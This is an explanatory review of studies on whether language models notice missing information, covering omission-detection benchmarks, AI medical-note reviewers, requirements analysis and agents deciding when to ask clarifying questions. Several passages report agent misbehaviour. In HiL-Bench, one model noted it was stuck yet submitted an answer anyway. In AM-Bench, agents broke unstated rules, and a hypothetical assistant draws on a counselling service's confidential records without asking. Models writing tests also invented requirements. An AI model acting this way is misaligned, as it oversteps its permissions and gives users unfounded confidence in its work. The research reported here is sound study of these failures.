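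Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because a long gap is easier to notice than scattered short ones. Reasoning improved scores by only 7.9 per cent, although the models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens (word fragments) per task, more than the 5,000 in the average task.

An ordinary comparison program instantly finds every deletion between two versions of a file, so these results matter little for that task. The models tested also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. AbsenceBench is more useful as a warning that skill at finding a fact in a long document is weak evidence of skill at finding a gap in one.

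### Checking a medical note against a conversation

File comparison no longer works when the complete version is worded differently. Some doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of the scribes' errors. The usual safeguard is a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reviewers detect omissions.

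The researchers first needed notes with a known omission, and making them took most of the work. Notes written by clinicians could not serve as the complete version, because all 98 that the researchers checked differed from their transcripts in some way that mattered, with an average of 7 to 11 such differences each. So the researchers extracted the facts from each transcript, used them to repair the note, and then removed one fact. This was also difficult, because a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove a fact completely, the result failed a check 44 per cent of the time, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

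Eight versions of the reviewer then scored each damaged note and its intact version. Guessing would give the damaged note the lower score half the time. The reviewers ranked the pair correctly 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a statement had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when something had been left out. In real use, there is no intact version to compare with. Without that comparison, the reviewer that was best at ranking pairs flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the complete ones. Asking several times, changing the wording and letting an optimiser rewrite the prompt made reviewers flag more or fewer notes overall, but hardly improved their ability to tell incomplete notes from complete ones.

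Fox and colleagues argue that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check. The business students who were asked to review their lists, and the software inspectors who had a general checklist, had much the same trouble. The model did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A version that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 per cent of the complete ones, and it named the missing fact. A version that did everything in a single prompt caught more omissions, flagging 36.9 per cent of the incomplete notes and 6.2 per cent of the complete ones, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes.

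The procedure resembles the way the researchers built their test, which could make it look better than it is. They respond that a cruder version with different prompts ranked pairs about as well. A physician who didn't know which reviewer had produced which judgment also agreed with the step-by-step reviewer on all ten disputed notes, though the physician co-wrote the paper.

A more serious reservation is that the eight ordinary reviewers ran without reasoning, to match the budgets that companies use in practice. The successful single prompt works only with reasoning switched on. A Google Gemini model whose reasoning could not be switched off found about 20 per cent of the omissions with an ordinary prompt and raised few false alarms. The lack of reasoning therefore partly explains why the ordinary reviewers missed nearly all the omissions, although the imbalance between additions and omissions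 remained with Gemini.

People miss omissions too, but they seem to miss errors about as often. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted errors.

### Writing the list from scratch

Listing first is easy when a transcript supplies the list, but a reviewer of an answer key or grading rubric has to work out what belongs there. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, compared how well models judge single answers with how well they write the full set of acceptable ones. In one task, the model was given 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had to list every word that fits. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 0.67 at listing and 0.93 at judging the words one by one. With reasoning, it scored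 0.98 at both. The gap also disappeared when smaller models wrote the rule as a short program and a computer applied it.

The gap between writing tests and judging directly remained for computer programs, where the model has to derive the right behaviour from a prose description. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score for writing such tests from 0.65 to 0.86, still below its 0.96 for judging programs directly. GPT-5.1 didn't improve at all. The tests tended to reject correct programs because the models invented requirements that weren't in the description. An AI reviewer that also invented requirements would have low precision.

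Chen and colleagues also asked models to review answer keys with planted faults. The models caught wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Some of those catches were luck, since models also report faults in flawless keys. With these false alarms subtracted, the detection rate in the word task was 30 per cent for additions and 9 per cent for omissions, and the 9 per cent could be due to chance. A correct answer left off a key isn't quite the same as a missing condition in a specification, but in both cases the reviewer can find the missing item only by thinking of it.

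### Specifications have no original

Most specifications come with neither an original nor a transcript. When the invented clinic replaces its appointment letters with text messages, its plan lists what each text will contain, but nothing in it hints that the old letters told some patients to fast. To point that out, a reviewer has to know that some blood tests require fasting and that appointment letters usually mention it. AbsenceBench tests careful comparison rather than this kind of knowledge, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Fu and colleagues say that a model that solved their benchmark might still handle omissions poorly elsewhere.

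Researchers have to decide what counts as missing. One solution is to hide part of a finished document. Luitel, Hassani and Sabetzadeh (2023) did this in *Improving Requirements Completeness* with BERT, an early language model trained to fill in blanked-out words. They blanked out words in the visible part of a requirements document and counted each of BERT's guesses as a hit if the term appeared only in the hidden part. With more guesses per blank, BERT hit more of the missing terms but also produced more irrelevant ones, so the researchers trained a filter to remove those. BERT did better than simpler methods.

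This method measures recall, because the researchers know exactly what they hid. But it counts words, and someone still has to turn a word such as "backup" into a requirement about backups. It also tests only for requirements that somebody once wrote down, so a good suggestion missing from the original document would count as noise.

### When a language model writes the answer key

A newer study, *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026), reports much better figures, but on weaker evidence. It defines a hidden assumption as something a requirement doesn't state but a competent software architect must take to be true in order to build what it describes. The system picks out suspicious words in a requirement, asks a language model what assumption lies behind each one, and offers an analyst possible answers. For "The system shall process user requests quickly", it might suggest replacing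 "quickly" with "within 200 ms". On 312 requirements with 847 hidden assumptions, the study reports a recall of 78 per cent and a precision of 81 per cent, compared with 53 and 41 per cent for a list of vague keywords.

The 78 per cent recall was measured against a set of 847 assumptions. The paper calls the annotation manual, but the procedure it describes is a program that sends each requirement to a language model and saves the reply. The recall figure may therefore mainly show that two language models identify similar assumptions. The test would not reveal a kind of assumption that both models miss.

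The rule for matching answers is also lenient. A predicted assumption counts as correct if it shares enough words, in the same order, with one on the list. The threshold is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Response time must be under 200 milliseconds" and "Response time must be under ten seconds" share five of their seven words, for a score of 0.71, so they would count as the same assumption.

The precision figure comes from a test with no complete requirements, because the annotation program discarded every requirement for which the model found no assumptions. The system flags at least one word in every sentence, since it compares each word's score with the highest score in that sentence. It is unknown how often it would raise pointless queries about a well-written requirement.

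Most of the paper's examples are vague words such as "quickly", "securely" and "user-friendly". These are closer to ambiguity than to omission, and a reader can see them on the page. The system also analyses one sentence at a time. From "the booking system will text the patient", it could perhaps infer that the clinic assumes every patient has a mobile phone. It would be less likely to detect that the plan leaves out who will tell patients about the change.

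### Asking experts whether suggestions are useful

Researchers can do without an answer key by showing the suggestions to people who know the field. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) worked with eSentire, a cybersecurity company. Their system, LENS, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a description of the company's software and the transcripts of twelve hour-long interviews about how staff work. LENS first extracted the requirements people had stated, then inferred unstated ones.

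The model inferred 104 such "latent" requirements. One interview covered a team lead's duties, which included writing up meetings with each analyst and listening to recorded calls. The model proposed software to draft the meeting notes and screen the calls. Two experts at the company, neither of them an author, rated how much time each suggestion would save. On average, they rated 75 per cent of the suggestions as saving a moderate or large amount of time. Their ratings agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). In about half of their comments, the experts complained of too little technical detail, and in another 16 per cent they said the company's tools could not do what the model proposed.

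The study also reports a recall of 100 per cent, but only for requirements the interviewees had stated outright, of which there seem to have been about 16. There is no recall figure for the latent requirements because nobody knows how many the model should have found. The 75 per cent is closer to precision, but even that comparison is generous, because Sivakumar and colleagues define a latent requirement as a plausible opportunity to introduce software. Many of the suggestions are therefore good ideas rather than omissions. Staff might welcome a program that drafts meeting notes, for example, but they would be unlikely to reject a new system for lacking one.

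The experts each spent four to five hours on the suggestions, or roughly two and a half minutes per suggestion. That seems a reasonable use of time for around 78 useful ideas. It would be a poor use if the aim were to find the two or three omissions that could make a project fail, because the ratings don't show whether the list included them.

"Completeness" can also mean something much narrower than having no omissions. Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, evaluated models on five kinds of requirements work, including writing a specification from app reviews. They scored a specification as complete if it covered the requests in the reviews the model had been given. A specification could therefore get full marks while omitting every requirement that the reviews didn't mention.

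### Comparing a model's list with an expert's

Decision analysts sometimes publish the full set of objectives they worked out with an organisation, and such a set can serve as an answer key. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert (2025) chose six published sets, on subjects from evacuating large buildings to developing drugs. They asked GPT-4o Mini, a small model, to list objectives for the same decisions. They then rated each list from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, and people who had written the original sets checked the ratings.

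The median score for completeness was 2.75. The lists usually had 20 objectives, but they were repetitive and incomplete. For evacuating a building, the model omitted the risk to rescuers and the effect on occupants' friends and relatives. For self-driving cars, it omitted speed and comfort. For assessing junior soldiers, the shorter prompt produced a list without motivation, resilience or work ethic.

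The model did much better on one decision, energy policy at a defence department, where its lists scored 6 and 5.5. Simon and Siebert suggest this is because the experts had drawn the objectives for this decision from public documents, which the model had probably seen in training. If so, the model is good at recalling what organisations have published about themselves, which would help least with a new kind of project.

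Telling the model what makes a good set of objectives, including that it should be complete, hardly changed the scores. Giving it both a procedure for thinking up objectives and an expert critique of its first attempt raised completeness from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity planning, but lowered it from 5 to 4.5 for drug development. The drug development score may have fallen because the model cut its list to six objectives.

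The scores are judgements rather than counts, so they can't be converted into a recall percentage. The standard of comparison was also high. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the building evacuation set and co-wrote the studies of business students' objectives, looked at the model's two lists for the evacuation decision. He said that "both lists are better than most individuals could create" but that neither was fit for a proper decision analysis. Larger models from the same period, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave broadly similar results on some of the prompts.

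Models can also be compared with experts on hazard analysis. STPA involves repetitive questions about each command in a system, which makes it attractive to automate. For *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a free tool to do this and tested it on engineers' analyses of real systems. They report that language models completed the tasks with high accuracy. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the model supplies breadth and recall and the engineer supplies judgement.

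However, a model that is accurate at each step can still miss hazards. It could fill in every row of the table correctly for a system diagram that is missing a sensor. To measure recall of hazards, researchers would have to withhold an expert analysis, let the model work from the system description alone, and count how many of the experts' hazards it found.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* also applies STPA to AI safety tools themselves. The hazards it identifies include reports sent out with unresolved validation errors and system descriptions altered to steer the analysis. An accidental gap in the description could mislead the model in the same way.

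### Certain omissions and realistic ones

The studies differ so much in what they count as missing that their scores can't be compared directly.

| Study | What counted as missing | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and colleagues | Lines the researchers deleted | Recall and precision |
| Fox and colleagues | A fact from the transcript, removed from the note | Share of damaged notes flagged, and false alarms |
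| Luitel and colleagues | Terms found only in the hidden part of a document | Recall and precision for words |
| Singh and colleagues | Assumptions that a language model had listed | Agreement with that list |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Whatever the reviewer proposed | Usefulness, according to two experts |
| Simon and Siebert | Objectives in a published expert set | Raters' judgement of completeness |

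Researchers can be certain that a line is missing from a document only if they deleted it themselves. But they may delete lines at random, whereas real authors leave out what seems too obvious to mention, what another department knows, or what has never happened. A random deletion might remove a requirement that the rest of the document still implies, which makes it easier to find than most real omissions.

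Project records would provide omissions that are both real and known, because they show what was added after a gap was discovered. Gallop's study of premortems used the surprises from a real torpedo project in this way. Researchers could test an AI reviewer on the 11 new requirements that engineers added to flight software after critical anomalies. They could give it the requirements as they stood at launch, then count how many of the 11 it suggests and how many suggestions it makes in total. They would have to use obscure projects, since a model that has read about the Mars Polar Lander will warn about false signals from landing legs by recalling that case.

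The study in which five language models looked for flaws in a benchmark's task definitions comes close to such a test, but its reference list covered all kinds of flaws, not only omissions. Pooling the five models' suggestions also means someone has to read five lists.

### Common conventions and rare conditions

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of which kinds of requirement language models supply without being told, although the researchers studied models carrying out tasks rather than reviewing documents. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some requirements came from prompts that developers had published. GPT-4o suggested others by listing what could go wrong or by examining the mistakes of smaller models. The researchers kept a requirement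 if at least one of three people thought it important.

They then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements and ran them on GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3. A short program or another language model checked the outputs against all 20 requirements, and the language models' verdicts agreed with people's 95.6 per cent of the time. A model counted as having guessed an unstated requirement if at least 98 per cent of its outputs met it.

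| Kind of unstated requirement | Share guessed |
| --- | --- |
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' prompts | 65.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |

Models supply the conventions that most documents of a kind share, but tend to miss conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. A typical format requirement, such as starting with a short summary, applies to nearly every answer, and companies train their models to write that way. In contrast, advice about visas matters only for a trip abroad, and a warning about the weather matters only if the weather will be bad. Models guessed conditional requirements like these about half as often as the average.

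A model can suggest requirements that it and similar models often fail to meet unprompted. The models guessed 65.2 per cent of the requirements from developers' prompts, so they must have guessed fewer than 41.1 per cent of the others, all of which GPT-4o had suggested. This is partly a result of the method, because GPT-4o drew some of its list from other models' mistakes. Still, it is a reason to run a separate review even when the same model will do the task.

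The figure for conditional requirements may also be too favourable, because a condition so unusual that neither GPT-4o nor any published prompt mentioned it could not be among the 60. Most of the requirements that engineers added to flight software after launch concerned rare events of that sort.

If the clinic's manager asks an AI reviewer whether anything is missing from the plan, the answer will probably cover the usual subjects, such as privacy, consent and staff training. Some of that will be useful. But the model is more likely to find a problem that occurs only on certain days, such as a text for a Monday appointment going out on Saturday, if the manager asks about particular situations, such as weekends, shared phones and appointments booked at short notice. Guide words such as "early" and "late" would produce similar questions. Fox and colleagues' results are consistent with this,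 since their reviewers improved once they had particular items to check.

A model that meets an unstated requirement by luck can also stop meeting it. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. After an update, performance fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. When prompts changed slightly, success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as success on stated ones.

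Trying to fix omissions by stating every requirement made the models worse at following instructions. They met 98.7 per cent of requirements when a prompt contained only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent and Llama 3.3 met 79.7 per cent. A few requirements conflicted, such as competing format demands, but many of those the models met less often had no obvious conflict with the rest. Newer models may handle longer lists, though probably not unlimited ones.

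Yang and colleagues had more success with a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state in the prompt. It improved results by 3.8 per cent on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40 per cent, often by dropping format requirements that the model would have met anyway. The program still needed the full list, because it scored every output against all 20 requirements, whether or not the prompt stated them. A prompt can therefore be shorter than the full specification. If a reviewer finds that the clinic's texts should mention fasting, that requirement belongs in the list the clinic tests against, even if the current model already mentions it without being told to.

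## Can an assistant draw out missing requirements by asking questions?

An assistant that can talk to a document's author can ask about what the author left out, while an AI reviewer that only reads the document has to guess. But each question takes time to answer, and the assistant first has to realise that there is something to ask about.

### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant that finds a gap in its instructions should ask about it when the chance of a wrong guess, times the cost of that mistake, is greater than the cost of the question:

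p × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of asking. Decision theorists have studied this trade-off since the middle of the twentieth century under the name "value of information".

Suppose an assistant is setting up text reminders for the invented clinic. The plan is to text patients 48 hours before each appointment, with no instructions for weekends. The assistant could assume that texts may go out on any day. If there is a 30 per cent chance that this is wrong, and staff would need two hours to fix the mistake, guessing takes up 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes of their time on average. Asking the manager takes 3 minutes, so the assistant should ask. Guessing would be better only if the chance of a mistake were below 3/120, or 2.5 per cent. The assistant might be even less sure whether the text should begin "Dear" or "Hello". But if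 changing the word takes 2 minutes, a guess with a 50 per cent chance of being wrong adds only 1 minute of work on average. That is less time than asking would take, so the assistant should pick one.

But the person may not know the answer. If *q* is the chance of a useful reply, the condition becomes q × p × L > c. If the manager had only a 5 per cent chance of being able to answer the weekend question, the value of asking it would fall from 36 minutes to 1.8, and asking would no longer be worthwhile. The rule also assumes that the assistant knows it is guessing, since an assistant that never considers weekends can't estimate *p*.

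Much of the work on having language models interview people goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues. Models asked participants about such things as their taste in articles and their moral judgements, then tried to predict their decisions in new cases. Participants reported that answering questions took less effort than writing a prompt or labelling examples, and that the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. This suggests that questions can bring out requirements a person would recognise but has not thought of, though the evidence is participants' impressions rather than a count of omissions.

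### Interviewing a client about a website

To measure how many missing requirements an interviewer finds, researchers need to know everything the client wants. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *REQELICITGYM*, therefore used invented clients. They started from 101 detailed descriptions of websites, including online shops, dashboards and job boards. Three doctoral students turned each description into a full list of requirements, then wrote a brief, averaging about 22 words, that kept the main functions and dropped the details. A brief might describe a website that can search for stocks and generate reports, but leave out what a report contains. The requirements missing from the briefs counted as implicit requirements. There were 632 of them, about six per website, covering how people use the site, what it displays and how it looks.

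A language model played the client. It was given the implicit requirements but revealed them only in reply to a relevant question. The model being tested could ask one question per turn, for up to 20 turns, and another model judged which requirements those questions had drawn out.

| Interviewer | Turns per interview | Requirements found | Use | Content | Style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
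| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 48% | 46% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 31% | 23% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 21% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 20% | 19% | under 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 12% | 16% | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 8% | 12% | under 1% |

Even the best model missed about two-thirds of the requirements. Some models stopped too soon. The judge's reply format allows only one requirement per question, so a model that asks four questions can find at most four of the roughly six requirements. But GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns and found only 13 per cent of the requirements. When the models could reason before each question, they asked useful questions earlier and most finished sooner, but only three of the seven found more requirements, and DeepSeek's share fell to 19 per cent.

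The models drew out almost no requirements about style. That may matter less than it appears from the table, because a client who dislikes a colour can usually get a new one within minutes. The score gives every requirement the same weight, however easy a wrong guess is to fix.

Jin and colleagues checked their simulated client against 33 real interviews about a hair salon's booking system and a chain of ski resorts by replaying the interviewers' questions and comparing the answers. In 8 per cent of the relevant cases, the simulated client revealed something the real person had withheld, and in 13 per cent it withheld something the real person had revealed. However, during this check the client also received a label marking each question as relevant or not, which made agreement easier. The paper's turn counts are also inconsistent. Twenty turns in each of 101 interviews would be about 2,000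 turns for GPT-5.2, but a breakdown by type of question has only 437. The shares of requirements found don't depend on those counts. The models are now about a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

### Gaps that appear only once the work begins

An interviewer in that test only has to ask questions, but in practice an agent usually has a job to do and must decide whether to interrupt it to ask. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tested this decision on 150 programming tasks and 150 database queries. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each task by removing facts, making them vague or contradicting them. For example, one task was to count the "quick pit stops" in a database without being told how quick a stop had to be. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42 per cent were missing information (omissions in the strict sense), 36 per cent were ambiguities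 and 22 per cent were contradictions.

The agents had a tool for asking a person questions, though a language model wrote the replies. If a question matched one of the planted gaps, the tool returned the missing fact. Otherwise, it returned "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, but that at least one model usually solved when it had all the facts. Most failures should therefore come from not asking for the missing facts rather than from a lack of skill.

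| Task | Model | Success with all the facts | Success when it had to decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Database | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
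| Programming | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Recall and precision measure the agent's questions against the planted gaps. The models solved 64 to 91 per cent of the tasks when they had all the facts, but 2 to 38 per cent when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

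The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely noticed a gap and went ahead on a wrong assumption. Claude often noticed a gap but didn't act on it. In 45 per cent of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. On the database tasks, Gemini tended to ask overly broad questions.

The benchmark combines recall and precision into a single score, Ask-F1, using the same harmonic mean as AbsenceBench:

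Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent uncovers four of the gaps by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 4/50, or 8 per cent. The ordinary average of the two is 44 per cent, but the agent's Ask-F1 score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5 per cent. An agent therefore can't get a high score by asking about everything.

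But Ask-F1 doesn't measure how much harm mistakes do. In the clinic example, 50 questions would take 150 minutes of the manager's time, and avoiding four mistakes would save 480 minutes. Under the rule for when to ask, the agent would be well worth having despite its low score, as long as the manager was willing to answer all 50 questions.

### What this means for reviewing a document

In a further experiment, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks and the tool for asking questions, but no access to the database or the notes about the business. Its recall fell from 63 to 11 per cent. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the text. The model usually had to see the data to notice missing facts and ambiguities. For example, a request for "overcrowded" schools looks complete until someone opens the database and finds no column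 that records overcrowding.

The 11 per cent comes from one model on one kind of task, and the researchers deliberately planted gaps that would appear only during the work, so it does not estimate how much a reviewer would find in an ordinary plan. But it suggests that anyone who wants a plan reviewed should supply more than the plan. The clinic could give an assistant the old appointment letters and a list of next week's appointments with the names removed, and ask it to draft the text messages. When it came to a fasting blood test, it would see an instruction in the letter that the text message had no place for. It might also find appointments with no mobile number. Someone who read only the plan would have to think of both problems unprompted.

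Newer models do much better on this benchmark. As of early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 has the top score, 79.7, on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3, about half the top score. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved. An older description on the same page gives Opus 4.6 only 24 per cent, so the test conditions may have changed and the new scores may not be comparable with those in the original paper.

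Solving a task nearly always requires filling every gap in it, so the leading models must now be finding all of the gaps in most tasks, on at least some attempts. The scores don't show how many needless questions the models ask. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

### Gaps that don't stop the work

An agent may ask useful questions when told to, yet fail to notice when it needs to ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these two skills separately in *AMBIG-SWE*, using models from 2024 and 2025. They removed important details from 500 software fault reports and gave the full versions to a simulated user whom the agents could question. Agents instructed to ask questions solved up to 74 per cent more of the problems than they did without asking. When asking was optional, most of them seldom asked or asked at the wrong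 times. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44 per cent of the shortened reports when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, and on 18 per cent when told that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three instructions tried, while Llama 3.1, when encouraged to ask, did so for nearly every report, including complete ones.

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows which kinds of gap agents overlook. It has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context includes details such as which files to use, and constraints are rules about what the agent may do. The researchers ran five models, each in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 20,160 runs in total. The table shows the complete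 version and the three with something missing.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both | Estimate if someone had answered the agents' questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

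An agent usually can't finish a task if the goal is missing, so it has a reason to ask. When a constraint was missing, the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but none of those runs met all the requirements. The clinic's assistant, for instance, might fill in missing phone numbers from the records of a counselling service that had promised patients not to share them. The mailing list would look better than before, and nothing in the work would prompt the assistant to ask about using those records.

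Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. The last column is an estimate that assumes runs in which an agent asked a question would have gone as well as that agent's runs with complete instructions. For missing constraints, the estimate rises from 0 to only 3.2 per cent. Since agents with complete instructions succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time, they must have asked in roughly 4 per cent (3.2/76.5) of the runs with missing constraints.

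The agents' near-total failure to obey unstated rules is partly due to the study's design. The researchers gave them tools that could reach forbidden information and marked them against rules that nobody had told them. A person in the same position would probably have broken some of those rules too, but many real specifications leave out rules in the same way. The harness also affected how often agents asked questions. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 27 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9 to 11 per cent for the other three harnesses. Developers may therefore be able to get agents to ask more often without training a new model.

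### How much a client's answers recover

In *SWE-CLAR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built their test from 100 real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which had paid at least $4,000. For each job, they used the client's first request and later conversation with the freelancer to work out what the client had wanted. The agent received the incomplete first request, questioned a simulated client and then built the software. A job counted as done only if the software passed every acceptance test.

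Two of the models attempted the jobs under four conditions:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No client to ask | 6% | 5% |
| Questions allowed throughout the work | 26% | 13% |
| All questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements supplied at the start | 75% | 71% |

When the models asked questions before coding, they closed more than half of the gap between their results with no client and their results with all the requirements. This is far better than the website interviews would suggest, but these models are newer and were explicitly told to settle essential details such as the program's inputs and outputs. The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 per cent of the jobs after asking questions.

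Even so, the models ended their interviews too early. Depending on the model, they fully drew out an average of 34 to 54 per cent of the requirements missing from the first request. They could still pass some tests without a full answer, because they might work out the rest from a partial answer or the project files, and because models follow many common conventions without being told to. When a client had fully explained a requirement, the agent still described it wrongly afterwards 3 to 6 per cent of the time.

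The agents did worse when they could keep asking questions during the work, which is surprising because they could still have asked them all at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers. Agents that could keep asking also described the requirements less accurately in a separate test. This fits that explanation, but it would also fit if they had asked less useful questions.

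### Early or late?

A question loses value as the work goes on, because the answer can arrive after the agent has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

where V(t) is the value of the missing information at time *t*, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. If the weekend question was worth 36 minutes at the start, and half of the assistant's actions have relied on its guess, the answer is now worth at most 18. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

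To measure how much agents lose by learning a missing fact late, the researchers stopped them from asking questions and instead supplied the fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the usual number of actions. In one set of short tasks, agents that learned the goal at the 10 per cent point succeeded 78 per cent of the time, almost as often as agents that knew it from the start. At the 30 per cent point, success fell to 50 per cent, and by the 70 per cent point it was no better than the roughly 40 per cent achieved by agents that never learned the goal. Learning which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway through.

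Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work in only one of the paper's three benchmarks, although the abstract presents this as a general result. Tasks in that benchmark took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 per cent point was the first or second action. In the second benchmark, a set of programming tasks, agents that learned the goal at the 90 per cent point still succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for agents that never learned it. Agents can rewrite code, so a wrong start on these tasks is easier to undo than the formula assumes. In the third benchmark, the timing made no clear difference because agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions.

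In a separate experiment, agents could choose when to ask, and they usually asked late, if at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An assistant can follow this advice to ask early and still look through the materials first, as long as it asks before building on assumptions. Looking first matters because agents in HiL-Bench couldn't see most of the gaps until they started work. The agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the project's files before and during the interview, and they began to write code only afterwards. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, Claude Sonnet models also explored the code first, then asked only for what they couldn't find there, and they learned about as much as models that asked more questions. The clinic's assistant could do the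 same by drafting a week's texts without sending them, asking about the problems it found, and only then setting up the system.

### Choosing which questions to ask

If two answers to a question would lead to the same result, a wrong guess costs nothing and there is no reason to ask. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, turned this idea into a procedure for programming tasks:

1. A model writes as many questions about the task as it can, with two plausible answers to each.
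2. It discards questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour or that the instructions already answer.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume the first answer and three that assume the second.
4. It runs all six on the same inputs. If at least two programs in each group agree on an output, and the two groups' outputs differ, the question stays.
5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, up to five, and drops any that earlier answers have settled.

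Three programs are written for each answer because a bug alone could make a single program differ from another. ClarifyGPT, an older method, looks for disagreement among programs written from the same instructions, so such bugs can lead it to ask needless questions.

The researchers tested the procedure on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Averaged over four models, 45 per cent of its questions matched one on the benchmark's list (precision), but it found only 38 per cent of the questions on that list (recall). The score combining the two was 41.2 per cent, compared with 27.3 for the best of the other methods. Checking the programs' behaviour takes computing time and can also lower recall. For GPT-5-mini, leaving out that step raised recall from 35 to 39 per cent but lowered precision from 36 to 28. When an omission could be dangerous, the longer list of questions produced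 without the check might be the better choice.

The clinic could apply the idea without any programming. An assistant could work through next month's appointments twice, once with texts going out at weekends and once without. The two schedules would differ for every Monday appointment, so it would be worth asking the manager whether texts should go out at weekends. If the assistant then compared keeping the texts in one file with keeping them in two, it would find that patients receive exactly the same messages, so it wouldn't need to ask the manager about that.

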